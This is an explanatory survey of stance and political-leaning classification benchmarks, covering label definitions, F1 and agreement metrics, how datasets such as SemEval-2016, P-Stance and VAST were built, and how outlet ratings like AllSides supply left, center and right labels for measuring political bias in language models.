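# Ideology and stance classification benchmarks for language models: labels, annotation problems and use in measuring political bias

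## Stance, ideology and the two ways of measuring bias

Stance classification is the task of deciding from a text whether its author is for or against a named person, policy or claim, or whether the text doesn't show either. Ideology classification places a text on a scale from left to right. Political scientists use both to turn large collections of tweets, speeches and news articles into data. Computer scientists use them to test language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, comparing results on public sets of labelled texts called benchmarks. Researchers also use the same texts and classifiers to find out whether a language model itself favors one political side.

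An invented post about an invented Senate primary reads, "Dana Reyes is the only grown-up in this race. So glad she's running!" Its sentiment, or emotional tone, is positive. Its stance is "for" Reyes and "against" her opponent, Tom Hale, though it never mentions him. Its political leaning is unclear because nothing in the wording places Reyes or the writer on the left or the right. If the post added "and she'll cut my taxes", many American readers would label it right-leaning, but the other three labels would stay the same. If the original post instead read "Hale is a fraud, vote Reyes", only the sentiment would change.

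The stance of a real post can differ from its sentiment. *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko, 2016) gives the example of a tweet that calls Jeb Bush the only sane candidate in the Republican lineup. A reader can infer that the tweeter is probably against Donald Trump. *On the Reliability and Validity of Detecting Approval of Political Actors* (Sen, Flöck and Wagner, 2020) labels the tweet as having positive overall sentiment, no sentiment toward Trump and a stance against him.

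### Sentiment, stance, leaning and politicalness

Stance is the position a text's author takes toward a target: for, against or neither. The target is a person, policy or claim, and someone has to choose it before labelling starts. A stance label therefore applies to a text and a target together. Mohammad and colleagues show that the wording of the target can reverse the label. A tweet defending the rights of pregnant women counts as "for" when the target is the legalization of abortion, and as "against" when the target is the pro-life movement.

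Burnham (2023), in *Stance Detection*, defines stance as how a person would answer a proposition. The classifier must then judge whether a human reader, given the text and its context, would infer that the author supports the proposition. The inference need only be likely, and it depends on what the reader knows. Someone who has never heard of Tom Hale can't label the Reyes post for stance toward him. Burnham found this problem in a widely used dataset, where annotators labelled one tweet supporting the television network Univision as against Trump and a similar tweet as neutral. Apparently only the first tweet's annotators knew that Trump had quarrelled with the network.

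Sentiment is a poor substitute for stance, although researchers have often used it as one. A person delighted to see Trump leave the White House writes in a positive tone but is against Trump. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) gives the example of someone who calls a policy "harsh but necessary", which is negative in tone but supports the policy. "I'm voting for Joe Biden" has a clear stance and hardly any tone. Measuring only sentiment about the target does not fully solve the problem. The survey *Stance Detection on Social Media* (2020) includes a tweet that is plainly negative about Hillary Clinton, although its author supports her.

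Political leaning is a text's position on the left-to-right scale, usually divided into left, center and right, and it does not require a target. Volf and Simko (2025) use these three classes in *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* but acknowledge that they leave out important distinctions. Left and right each range from moderate to extreme, a person can be left on economics and right on culture, and one article can support the left on one topic and the right on another. In the American data that dominate the field, left mostly means liberal and Democratic, and right means conservative and Republican. Leaning also differs from the author's party, since a Republican senator can write a post with no political leaning.

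Before classifying a text's leaning, it is necessary to check whether the text is political at all. Volf and Simko call this property politicalness, and count a text as political if politics is its main topic. They concede that it would be better to test whether the text expresses a political opinion, since an encyclopedia article about a parliament is about politics without leaning either way, but they judged that this would require much finer data. The check matters because a classifier with three leaning labels will assign one of them to any text, even a recipe. The Reyes post passes the check but has no visible leaning. An annotator forced to choose would probably label it as center, along with texts that argue for centrist policies.

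Inferring political leaning from stance requires a rule connecting the two, such as treating support for Clinton as left-leaning and opposition to her as right-leaning. These rules are convenient but sometimes wrong. For example, a Bernie Sanders supporter who attacked Clinton in 2016 opposed her from the left.

### What a benchmark consists of

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, describe a benchmark as one or more datasets plus a metric that together represent a task and that a research community adopts as a shared way to compare methods. Stance datasets pair each text with a target, while ideology datasets contain texts without targets. Every item has a gold label, which the dataset's makers treat as correct. This label may come from the majority of several annotators or from the reputation of the newspaper that printed the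 article. Both methods rely on human judgment, so the gold label can be wrong, in which case a classifier loses points for answering correctly.

Benchmark makers usually split the texts into training data, from which a classifier learns, and test data, on which researchers score it. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) includes this separation in its definition of a test dataset, since a program could otherwise score well by memorizing. SemEval-2016, a widely used stance competition, has 2,914 training tweets and 1,249 test tweets. A language model can also classify from an instruction alone (zero-shot) or with a few labelled examples added (few-shot), which leaves most or all of the training data unused.

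### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose a classifier has labelled 100 test posts for stance toward Reyes. A confusion matrix shows how often each true class received each predicted label.

| Gold label | Predicted for | Predicted against | Predicted neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | 24 | 3 | 3 | 30 |
| Against | 4 | 40 | 6 | 50 |
| Neither | 4 | 7 | 9 | 20 |
| Total | 32 | 50 | 18 | 100 |

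The correct answers lie on the diagonal: 24 + 40 + 9 = 73, so accuracy is 0.73. Precision for a class is the share of the classifier's predictions of that class that are correct. It predicted "for" 32 times and was right 24 times, which gives 0.75. Recall is the share of the true members of the class that the classifier found, here 24 of 30, or 0.80. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

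F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score for the "for" class is 0.77. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A classifier with a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.1 gets an F1 of 0.18, while the plain average is 0.55.

The other two classes have F1 scores of 0.80 ("against") and 0.47 ("neither"). Macro-F1 is the plain average of all three, 0.68, so each class counts equally however few texts it has. This penalizes a program that answers "against" every time, which gets an accuracy of 0.50 on these posts but a macro-F1 of only 0.22.

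Similar scores can mislead a reader who compares papers. Micro-F1 is identical to accuracy when every text gets exactly one label. Weighted F1 averages the classes in proportion to their size (0.73 here). Some stance benchmarks average only "for" and "against", which gives the same classifier a score of 0.79. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, points out that researchers use "macro-F1" for two different formulas, whose results can differ by as much as 0.5. Opitz checked 42 overview papers from recent classification competitions and found that fewer than a quarter included a formula.

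Precision for a class depends on how common the other classes are, although recall doesn't. This matters for any comparison between two sets of texts, because the same classifier can score differently on each. If the number of "neither" posts in the table doubled from 20 to 40 and the classifier made the same kinds of mistakes at the same rates, it would wrongly label 8 of them "for" instead of 4. Recall for "for" would remain 0.80, but precision would drop from 0.75 to 0.67 and F1 from 0.77 to 0.73.

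### Agreement between annotators

Gold labels are only as good as the annotators' ability to agree. The percentage of texts on which two annotators agree makes them look more consistent than they are when one label is rare. Artstein gives an extreme example from biology, a text in which about 200 of some 19,000 words belong to the passages the annotators are looking for. If two annotators each marked 200 words, with none in common, they would still agree on 98% of the words.

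Agreement coefficients correct for this by subtracting the agreement to expect by chance. Cohen's kappa, for two annotators, is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people label 100 posts, and each marks 90 as "against" and 10 as "for". They agree on 84 "against" posts and 4 "for" posts, so observed agreement is 0.88. If they had assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would have agreed with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33. If each person had used the two labels equally often, chance agreement would have been 0.50, and the same observed agreement would have given a kappa of 0.76.

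Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. On the lopsided example it comes to 0.34, almost the same as kappa. It has the advantages of working with any number of annotators and being able to treat some disagreements as worse than others. On a left-to-right scale, for example, a split between left and right can count four times as heavily as one between left and center. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, think such weighted coefficients suit many annotation tasks better, but warn that the weights make the result harder to interpret.

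### The model as classifier and the model as author

"Political bias" has two meanings in this field, each measured differently. It can mean that a model makes more or different mistakes on texts from one political side, or that the model's own writing leans to one side. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) said that researchers had no general definition of political bias and proposed one for the second meaning: a consistent lean on the left-to-right scale. By that definition, a model that argues for both sides is not biased, however strongly it argues. Neither kind of bias implies the other, since a model whose own writing leans strongly to one side could still classify other people's tweets fairly.

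In the first use, the language model is the classifier, and researchers compare its errors by political side. Ng, Cruickshank and Lee (2024), in *Examining the Influence of Political Bias on Large Language Model Performance*, sorted stance-labelled texts into left-leaning and right-leaning, for example by treating support for Clinton as left and opposition to her as right. They had models classify the stances, computed an F1 score for each side, and tested whether the difference between the two was zero. Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues (2025), in *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?*, compare recall alone, using a measure called equal opportunity. They apply it to dialect and reading difficulty, but it also works for political sides. If a model recognizes 45 of 50 supportive texts from the left and 40 of 50 from the right, the difference is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10, where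 zero would mean equal treatment. With either measure, the difference is evidence about the model only if the two sets of texts are about equally hard and their gold labels equally sound. If the right-leaning tweets in a dataset are more sarcastic, for example, even a fair classifier will do worse on them.

In the second use, the language model writes the text and a separate classifier labels it. Faulborn and colleagues gave models political statements, collected free-text answers and trained a classifier to mark each answer as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated. They dropped the unrelated answers and, separately for left-wing and right-wing statements, subtracted the share that disagreed from the share that agreed. The score is the right-wing figure minus the left-wing figure, divided by two, and runs from −1 (left) to 1 (right). Suppose a model agrees with 60 of 100 left-wing statements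 and disagrees with 20, which gives 0.40, and agrees with 30 of 100 right-wing ones and disagrees with 50, which gives −0.20. Its score is (−0.20 − 0.40) / 2 = −0.30. A model that agrees with everything scores 0 because its two figures are equal. *Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) compared ruling parties with their oppositions instead of left with right. It had models respond to posts by politicians from 23 countries and used a second model to judge whether each reply was supportive, opposed, neutral or uncertain.

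The second use has the same problems as the first, because the classifier that labels the answers can also be more accurate for one side than the other. If it labels one in five of the agreements with right-wing statements as neutral, the model in the example scores −0.33 instead of −0.30, even though its answers haven't changed.

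## How stance datasets are built

Later stance datasets borrow heavily from one made for a 2016 contest in SemEval, a series in which teams submit programs for the same language task. *SemEval-2016 Task 6* (Mohammad, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2016) reports on the contest, which was the first in the series about stance in tweets. *A Dataset for Detecting Stance in Tweets*, by the same team, describes the data.

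### SemEval-2016, from targets to test set

The organizers first picked six targets that people routinely argued about on Twitter and that most Americans would recognize: atheism, the feminist movement, the legalization of abortion, Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and the claim "Climate change is a real concern". They did this instead of drawing tweets at random and identifying the targets afterwards because annotators struggle to judge stance on subjects they don't know. Classifiers of the time also often learned each target separately, and so needed many examples of each one.

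To find tweets, the organizers listed three kinds of hashtag: favorable ones such as #Hillary4President, hostile ones such as #HillNo, and ambiguous ones such as #Hillary2016. The search returned about 2 million tweets. They removed retweets, tweets with links, and tweets whose search hashtag was not at the end, which left about 1.7 million. Then they deleted the search hashtags, since one like #HillNo would reveal the stance. A tweet usually still reads as a normal sentence after a hashtag is deleted from the end.

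The organizers sampled up to 1,000 tweets per target, in equal parts from the three kinds of hashtag. The hashtag didn't determine the label, because tweets with a favorable hashtag quite often oppose the target, and some tweets show no stance once the hashtag is removed. For climate change, the organizers found no hashtag used mainly by supporters, and many of the tweets that annotators later labeled "for" had ambiguous hashtags.

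This kind of sampling yields far more opinionated tweets than an ordinary search would. Beck, Yazdani and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Prompting For Stance Detection On Social Media*, built a German dataset about Covid-19 measures by sampling tweets evenly over time, and 80% of the tweets took no side. In SemEval-2016, about a quarter took no side. The SemEval organizers wanted a low share because a dataset in which 99% of tweets show no stance would be little use for training or testing. But a classifier's precision will probably be lower on unfiltered tweets, where "neither" is far more common.

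At least eight workers on the crowdsourcing site CrowdFlower then judged each tweet. They chose the most likely of four options: the tweet implies that its author supports the target, opposes it, or is neutral toward it, or the tweet gives no clue. The instructions defined support broadly, to include praising an ally of the target, attacking an opponent, or echoing someone else's favorable view. A few "for" labels may therefore describe a quoted opinion that the author doesn't share. A second question asked whether the tweet expressed an opinion about the target, an opinion about something else, or no opinion. The organizers labelled some tweets themselves as a check and discarded all answers from workers who matched fewer than 70% of those labels.

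A person who writes that Clinton has strengths and weaknesses, and that they could vote either way, is "neutral", while a person who writes only about the weather gives "no clue" to their stance. Workers chose "neutral" less than 1% of the time according to the competition paper, and less than 0.1% according to the dataset paper. The organizers merged the two options into one class, "neither", which in this dataset almost always means that workers found no clue.

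The organizers then kept a tweet only if at least 60% of its annotators had chosen the same label, which with eight annotators means five. Mohammad and colleagues call the threshold somewhat arbitrary and write that about 25% of the tweets failed it. The loss appears to be closer to 19%, since 4,870 of the roughly 6,000 sampled tweets remained. The filter removed the hardest tweets from both the training and test data, so a score on SemEval-2016 describes performance on tweets that most people read the same way.

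For five of the targets, the organizers sorted the tweets by date and used the first 70% for training (2,914 tweets) and the last 30% for testing (1,249). This resembles real use, in which a classifier learns from old posts and labels new ones. It also means the mix of labels shifts between the two parts. "Against" rises from 48% of the training tweets to 57% of the test tweets, and on climate change "for" rises from 54% to 73%. Only about 15 training tweets and 11 test tweets oppose the climate claim.

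A separate contest covered the sixth target, Donald Trump, and provided no labelled tweets about him for training. Teams classified 707 tweets about him. They could use the labelled tweets on the other five targets, plus about 78,000 unlabelled tweets the organizers had collected with Trump hashtags.

### The 2016 results

Both contests scored entries by averaging the F1 scores for the "for" and "against" labels and multiplying by 100. Nineteen teams entered the contest that provided training data, and the best, from the research organization MITRE, scored 67.82. MITRE first trained its program to predict hashtags in a large set of unlabelled tweets, then trained it on the labelled ones. The organizers' baseline beat every team with a score of 68.98. It was a support vector machine (an older type of classifier) that used only short sequences of words and letters.

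A second baseline ignored the tweet and always gave the most common label for the target, which was "for" on climate change and "against" on the other four. It scored 65.22, and fourteen of the nineteen teams did worse. The score is so high because the official metric pools all five targets, so the climate tweets supply the "for" answers and the rest supply the "against" answers. Scored on one target at a time, the same baseline gets between 37 and 42. A SemEval-2016 score in the high sixties is therefore only a few points above a baseline that never reads the tweet.

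In the Trump contest, the best of nine teams scored 56.28 and the runner-up 44.66. The winning team wrote keyword rules to label the unlabelled Trump tweets, then trained a neural network on those tweets. A classifier trained only on the other five targets scored 28.43, slightly below the 29.72 for answering "against" every time.

Programs did much worse when the opinion in a tweet concerned someone or something other than the target. MITRE scored 72.49 on tweets with an opinion about the target and 44.48 on the others. The winner of the Trump contest scored 67.19 and 25.77. Mohammad and colleagues attribute the gap to the harder inference these tweets require, which is plausible, but the label counts probably contribute too. By the percentages in the dataset paper, roughly 1,760 of the 4,870 tweets express an opinion about something else, and only about 57 of those are labeled "for", so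 half of the official score on such tweets depends on very few examples.

### How a tweet can take a side on a target it never names

About 30% of the Clinton tweets contain neither "Hillary" nor "Clinton", and about 65% of the abortion tweets lack the words "abortion", "pro-life" and "pro-choice". Some of these tweets lack the words only because their hashtags were deleted. Annotators could still label many of them from other evidence.

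Sometimes the tweet describes the target instead of naming it, as when someone plans to vote for "Monica Lewinsky's Ex-boyfriends Wife". Sometimes it mentions an event tied to the target, as in "Benghazi must be answered for #Jeb16". A reader who knows that Republicans blamed Clinton for the 2012 attack in Benghazi, and that Jeb Bush was running for the Republican nomination, will conclude that the author opposes Clinton. When the target is an issue, an argument is often enough to show the author's stance. Someone who asks who speaks for the baby, for example, has taken a side on abortion. Such conclusions can be wrong. Whoever wrote the tweet praising Jeb Bush might have liked Trump as well.

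Niu and Zhang (2026), in *SICI*, tried to measure how much guessing a text requires. Their index uses seven properties, each scored from 0 (easy) to 4 (hard). Among them are whether the text names the target, whether it is mainly about the target, how much background knowledge it calls for, and whether its tone matches its stance. The formula is

SICI = 0.65 × (mean score / 4) + 0.35 × (highest score / 4)

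The index includes the second term because a single obstacle can be enough to stop a reader from understanding a text. A text that scores 4 for background knowledge and 0 on everything else gets 0.44, compared with 0.14 from the mean alone. GPT-4o-mini assigned the scores, and the paper doesn't check them against human judgments. Still, on SemEval-2016 and another dataset, language models from before 2025 made more mistakes on texts with a higher index.

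### What the datasets of 2020 and 2021 changed

SemEval-2016 is small, its tweets are short, and it covers six targets. Its successors each fixed some of this, usually at a cost elsewhere.

Li, Sosea and colleagues (2021) built *P-Stance* to provide more data and longer tweets on a single subject. They collected about 2.8 million tweets during the 2020 US presidential election, using the same three kinds of hashtag. The targets were Donald Trump, Joe Biden and Bernie Sanders. They also tried Kamala Harris but couldn't find enough tweets. They dropped tweets of fewer than 10 words as too easy or too noisy, and tweets in the finished dataset average 30 words, compared with 17 in SemEval-2016. They also treated hashtags differently, removing revealing ones from the end of a tweet but replacing those that contained the target's name with a neutral version, so that #NeverBernie became #Bernie.

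For P-Stance, three workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk labelled each of 30,000 tweets as "favor", "against", "none" or "I don't know". To check the workers, Li and colleagues included 100 tweets they had labelled themselves in every batch of 1,000. They discarded the work of anyone who got more than a quarter of these wrong, so more than 20% of the data had to be relabelled. The workers had trouble agreeing on "none", so Li and colleagues dropped that class along with "I don't know", leaving 21,574 tweets labelled "favor" or "against". This made the labels cleaner, but a classifier trained only on P-Stance does not learn to recognise tweets about Biden that show no stance toward him.

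For *Will-They-Won't-They*, Conforti, Berndt and colleagues (2020) used experts instead of crowd workers to label 51,284 tweets about five proposed company mergers, four in healthcare plus Disney's purchase of 21st Century Fox. Ten people from the economics faculty at Cambridge, from master's students to lecturers, spent four months on the labelling, and two to six of them judged each tweet. The purpose was to track whether the market thought a rumored merger would go through.

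Because of that purpose, the target is in effect the claim "these companies will merge", and the labels don't record whether a tweet's author approves of the deal. "Support" is for tweets stating that the merger will happen, and "refute" is for tweets that doubt it. One tweet warns that cancer patients will suffer if CVS buys Aetna. Its author plainly dislikes the deal, but the correct label is "comment", because the tweet doesn't predict whether the deal will succeed. A fourth label, "unrelated", covers tweets that mention the companies but not the merger, so this dataset separates texts that SemEval-2016 would have put together under "neither". "Support" and "refute" are rare, and together they account for under 10% of the tweets on the Disney deal.

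Neither dataset helps much with targets that have no labelled examples. Allaway and McKeown (2020), in *Zero-Shot Stance Detection*, built VAST for such targets. It has 5,634 topics, with a median of one example per topic. The texts are readers' comments from a debate section of the *New York Times*. A program extracted a candidate topic for each comment from older annotations. Three Mechanical Turk workers then listed topics they thought the comment was about. They also labelled the comment's stance on the program's topic, or corrected that topic if it made no sense. One comment can therefore appear several times with different labels. For example, a comment asking why customers should help out restaurant owners is labelled as for a living wage and against restaurant owners.

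The 3,006 test examples include 600 topics that don't occur in the training data. Allaway and McKeown checked whether these were rewordings of training topics, such as "tax policy" for "taxation policy", and found that 16% were close matches.

VAST is large but has two weaknesses. First, nearly half of its 23,525 examples use topics that the workers listed themselves, and these examples reuse the stance the worker gave for a different topic. Allaway and McKeown call them noisy and keep them out of the test data. The second weakness affects the test data. Workers produced only 350 neutral examples, so a program made thousands more by pairing comments with randomly chosen topics, such as a comment about medical websites with the topic "home schoolers". These make up more than nine in ten neutral examples. A classifier can label them correctly just by detecting that the comment and topic are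 unrelated, which is easier than recognizing that a comment about a topic takes no side. *EZ-STANCE* (Zhao and Caragea, 2024) introduced a larger dataset for unseen targets, with 47,316 pairs of text and target.

*TweetEval* (Barbieri, Camacho-Collados and colleagues, 2020) bundled seven tweet classification tasks into one benchmark so that researchers would all test on the same splits. Its stance task reuses the SemEval-2016 tweets and labels, without the Trump tweets, and keeps the same 1,249 test tweets and official metric. Barbieri and colleagues set aside a random 294 of the 2,914 training tweets for tuning. These date from the same period as the other training tweets, while the test tweets are later, which may be one reason their best model averaged 72.9 on the tuning set and only 69.3 on the test set.

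### Datasets that keep the conversation

In all these datasets, annotators see each text in isolation. Many posts are replies, and the stance of a reply such as "exactly" is unclear without the post it answers. Adding the context afterwards rarely works. When Beck and colleagues went back to Twitter for information about the users who posted older tweets, they could retrieve it for only 859 of 4,163 tweets from SemEval-2016 and 9,263 of 51,284 from Will-They-Won't-They. For the rest, users had deleted the tweets or made their accounts private, or Twitter had suspended the accounts. Several datasets from 2026 therefore include context collected along with each post.

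*A Context-Aware Dataset for Stance Detection in Bioethical Controversies on Reddit* (Huang, Dai et al., 2026) describes BioStance, a dataset of 39,600 posts and comments on abortion, euthanasia, gene editing, human clinical trials, mandatory vaccination and organ transplants. Huang and colleagues searched Reddit by keyword, used the language model GPT-3.5 to remove irrelevant posts, and dropped comments of fewer than fifteen words. Three crowd workers, who could see the post that started the discussion, then labelled each item as "favor", "against" or "none". They were instructed to judge the comment's stance toward the target, not its agreement with another user. The dataset also records where each comment appears in the discussion.

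A third of the items are replies to other comments, but the guidelines mention only the original post as context, not the comment being answered. The choice of targets also affects the balance of labels. Only 8% of the items on organ transplants are against them and 59% are labelled "none", probably because few people object to transplants as such.

Zhang, Niu and Zhang (2026) gave annotators more context in *TikStance*, a dataset of 161 TikTok videos about Trump, Biden or Harris and 13,876 comments on them. Annotators could watch the video and read the whole chain of replies above a comment. They labelled the stance of the video and of each comment separately, always toward the same politician, so a comment praising a video hostile to Trump counts as against Trump. Zhang and colleagues also removed off-topic threads before labelling and reserved "none" for relevant comments that take no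 position, whereas "none" in BioStance also includes irrelevant comments.

*TruthStance* (Ameen, Brown and colleagues, 2026) has no fixed targets. Its data come from Truth Social, Trump's social network, and the target of each comment is the claim in the post or comment it answers. Ameen and colleagues infer a comment's stance toward the original post from the stances along the chain of replies. If Ben attacks Ann's post and Carla attacks Ben's reply, Carla presumably sides with Ann, although she might disagree with both. A neutral reply prevents this inference, so they leave out everything below it.

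People labelled only about 750 of these comments for stance, and a language model labelled another 107,873. The best model setup was right on 84% of the human-labelled comments. At that accuracy, if errors are independent, both steps of a two-step chain will be right only about 70% of the time. *PolitiSky24* (2025) also uses a language model, but to label users instead of posts. The model labels each Bluesky user's stance on Trump and on Harris based on that user's most relevant posts.

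| Dataset | Size | Targets | Labels | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2016 | 4,870 tweets | Atheism, climate change, feminism, abortion, Clinton, Trump | Favor, against, neither | At least 8 crowd workers per tweet |
| TweetEval stance | 4,163 of the SemEval-2016 tweets | The same without Trump | Same as SemEval-2016 | Same as SemEval-2016 |
| Will-They-Won't-They | 51,284 tweets | 5 company mergers | Support, refute, comment, unrelated | 10 experts, 2 to 6 per tweet |
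| VAST | 23,525 comment–topic pairs (18,545 in the published splits) | 5,634 topics | Pro, con, neutral | 3 crowd workers per pair; a program made most neutral pairs |
| P-Stance | 21,574 tweets | Trump, Biden, Sanders | Favor, against | 3 crowd workers per tweet |
| TruthStance | About 750 comments labelled by people, 107,873 by a model | The claim in the post or comment above | For, against, neutral | 2 coders; a language model |
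| BioStance | 39,600 Reddit posts and comments | 6 bioethical issues | Favor, against, none | 3 crowd workers per item |
| TikStance | 161 videos, 13,876 comments | Trump, Biden, Harris | Favor, against, none | 3 of 12 trained annotators per item |

### Which datasets are still in use

Researchers still usually test models, even new ones, on the old datasets. Nguyen and Kim (2025), in *Is External Information Useful for Stance Detection with LLMs?*, tested eight language models on SemEval-2016, P-Stance and a set of Covid-19 tweets, and called all three widely used. Beck and colleagues (2026) and *Zero-shot Tweet-Level Stance Detection Enhanced by External Knowledge and Reflective Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) both used SemEval-2016 and Will-They-Won't-They. Niu and Zhang mainly used SemEval-2016 and VAST, along with part of P-Stance. Li, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Can Decision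 Models Understand Stance?*, ran GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 on all 3,006 test examples of VAST. None of these papers uses TweetEval's version of SemEval-2016 by name, but the 1,249 test tweets in Niu and Zhang's study are the same as TweetEval's.

Researchers studying stance in conversations have settled on two somewhat older datasets, MT-CSD and ZS-CSD. MT-CSD has 15,876 English examples about Bitcoin, Tesla, SpaceX, Biden and Trump, and ZS-CSD has 17,063 Chinese conversations and 280 targets. *Not All or None* (2026) tests models on both, and Li and colleagues also use ZS-CSD.

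## Where left, center and right labels come from

Stance labels usually come from people who have read the text, but dataset makers tend to copy labels for political leaning from something attached to it. This can be the outlet that published the text, the author's party, the politics of the people who shared it, or the instruction a language model followed when writing it. Researchers call this distant supervision. It can produce millions of labels, but each source measures something slightly different from the leaning of the text.

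### Ratings of outlets

The main source of these labels is AllSides, an American company that has rated the political bias of news sources since 2012. AllSides gives each outlet or writer a score from −6 (farthest left) to +6 (farthest right) and one of five labels. A score of −3 or lower means Left, −2.99 to −1 means Lean Left, and −0.99 to +0.99 means Center, with matching cut-offs on the right. Dataset makers usually merge the two left labels and the two right labels to get three classes.

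Most AllSides scores come from editorial reviews and blind surveys. In an editorial review, a panel of six to nine people, drawn equally from left, center and right, looks through an outlet's homepage, photos and recent articles, and each panelist picks a number. AllSides averages the numbers within each political group and then averages the three groups, though the panel can unanimously override the result. In a blind survey, members of the public rate headlines and articles without knowing their source, and AllSides again averages by political group. The panels use no scoring rubric, and AllSides calls their judgments subjective. A rating therefore measures how an outlet looks to a politically balanced group of Americans.

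The two methods can give different ratings. AllSides (2025) describes a survey in which 543 people rated the opinion pages of the *Wall Street Journal* Lean Left on average, while a panel rated them Lean Right. AllSides kept the panel's rating. If it had followed the survey, a three-class dataset using its ratings would have labeled all the paper's opinion columns left instead of right.

The panels base their ratings partly on which stories an outlet chooses, where it puts them on the homepage and what it leaves out, which can't be seen in a single article. An outlet could get a Lean Left rating by running many soberly written stories about wrongful deportations. The label would be wrong for most of its articles even though it suited the outlet.

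Ratings also change. AllSides' *Associated Press* page lists an editorial review from August 2020 that placed the news agency in the center. By 2023 its label was Lean Left, and in 2024 it became Left. AllSides' *AP’s Bias Shifts from Left to Lean Left, But Barely* (2026) reports that a new review in May 2026 moved the agency's average from −3.02 to −2.93, just across the cut-off, so the label went back to Lean Left. In a three-class dataset, the move from Center would change the agency's label, but the 2026 move would not.

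*POLITICS* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used outlet ratings to build BIGNEWS, a collection of about 3.7 million articles on US politics from 11 outlets. All of an outlet's articles from January 2000 to June 2021 got the same label, and AP, *USA Today* and *The Hill* counted as center. AllSides has since put AP on the left and, according to *Bing News Bias Analysis, 2025* (Weinzierl and Mastrine, 2025), rates *USA Today* as Lean Left. These two outlets supply 450,049 of the 772,194 center articles in the balanced version of BIGNEWS, so updating their ratings would relabel 58% of that class as left-leaning. The old labels weren't necessarily wrong, since the outlets may have moved after 2021.

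Another rating company labels AP differently. Ad Fontes Media's *AP Bias and Reliability* puts it in the "Middle" category, with a score of −2.24 on a scale from −42 to +42. That is about 5% of the way from the center to the left end, whereas AP's AllSides score is almost halfway.

### Ratings of single articles

Unlike AllSides, Ad Fontes Media starts by rating individual articles and shows. At least three analysts rate each article, including one who identifies as right-leaning, one as center-leaning and one as left-leaning. The company then calculates an outlet's score as a weighted composite of its article and show scores. Of the common labels, these article scores come closest to the leaning of the text itself, at least as three politically different readers judge it.

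Turning the scores into classes requires cut-offs. A second paper titled *Whose Side Are You On?* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and Chhabra, 2025), unrelated to the one about politicians in 23 countries, classes articles below −14 as liberal, those above +14 as conservative and those in the middle third of the scale as neutral. The resulting dataset has 33,396 articles for training and 1,000 for testing. Such datasets are rare because three trained people have to read every article.

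### Authors, audiences and language models

An author's party is the easiest label to verify. One public dataset contains tweets by Democrats and Republicans, and another contains passages from the two parties' platforms. Liu and colleagues also used speeches from Congress, each labelled liberal or conservative. Party is a better label for platforms, which parties write to set out their positions, than for tweets, which may not be political. A Republican senator's Thanksgiving greeting, for example, is labelled right-leaning.

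Another method infers the leaning of a text or video from its audience. Researchers estimate the politics of Twitter users from the politicians and news outlets they follow, then score an item by combining the estimates for the users who shared it. Haroon and colleagues took 645,187 YouTube videos scored this way from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative) and used a classifier to select the 49,894 political ones. They labeled videos at −0.33 or below as liberal, those at 0.33 or above as conservative, and the rest as neutral.

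This method does not analyze the content itself, so if liberals share a conservative speech to mock it, the speech will appear less conservative than it is. The middle of the scale is also ambiguous. Suppose six users with a score of 0.8 and four with a score of −0.6 share a video. The average is 0.24, so the video counts as neutral, although nobody near the middle shared it. Videos with few viewers get no reliable score. The method has become harder to use since 2023, when Twitter became X and large-scale data collection became expensive.

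Finally, two datasets consist of short political statements that GPT-4 generated together with their labels. The statements may not express anyone's real opinions. Their labels reflect what GPT-4 writes when prompted to sound left or right, which may be close to caricature. Volf and Simko trained four small classifiers on the larger dataset, which has only two classes. All four labelled new statements from it with an F1 score of about 0.99. The same four types of classifier scored between 0.66 and 0.75 on the politicians' tweets, which also have two classes.

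### Baly's 34,737 articles

In *We Can Detect Your Bias*, Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues (2020) set out to avoid outlet-level labels. Their dataset has 34,737 articles from 73 outlets on 109 topics, with 12,003 articles labeled left, 9,743 center and 12,991 right.

The articles come from AllSides, a website that shows left, center and right coverage of the same topic side by side. Baly and colleagues downloaded every article with its label, topic, outlet, author and date. Because AllSides looks for articles from all three sides on each topic, the classes are fairly balanced within the most frequent topics, such as elections and immigration. A classifier therefore can't do well just by learning that one side writes more about immigration.

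A classifier could still learn to recognize the outlets. To make this harder, Baly and colleagues removed author and outlet names from the texts. They also built a test set of 1,200 articles, 100 from each of 12 outlets, and two versions of the training data, one with nothing from those 12 outlets and one that adds their remaining 5,470 articles. A classifier that has learned to recognize outlets instead of politics should do much worse when trained on the first version.

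In 1,080 of the articles, or 3.11%, the label differs from the outlet's. Baly and colleagues conclude that copying an outlet's label to its articles generally works but leaves many exceptions. Volf and Simko use the figure to argue that outlet-level labels are accurate enough in the other news datasets they collected.

AllSides probably didn't label each article independently of its outlet. Baly and colleagues write that it labels individual articles through blind surveys, editorial reviews, third-party analysis, independent reviews and community feedback, but AllSides uses these methods to rate outlets and writers. It then uses the ratings to choose a balanced set of articles for its newsfeed, which, according to Weinzierl and Mastrine, displays the perspective of the source.

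Weinzierl and Mastrine, who both work for AllSides, took the same approach when they measured the political balance of Bing News, using only the outlet's rating and "not the content of the article itself". They labeled an AP report about a weakening hurricane as Left, along with a HuffPost recommendation of a shower cleaner. AllSides may have handled articles differently when Baly and colleagues collected theirs. But if most article labels are copied from outlet labels, the two will agree about 97% of the time even if the outlet labels describe the articles poorly.

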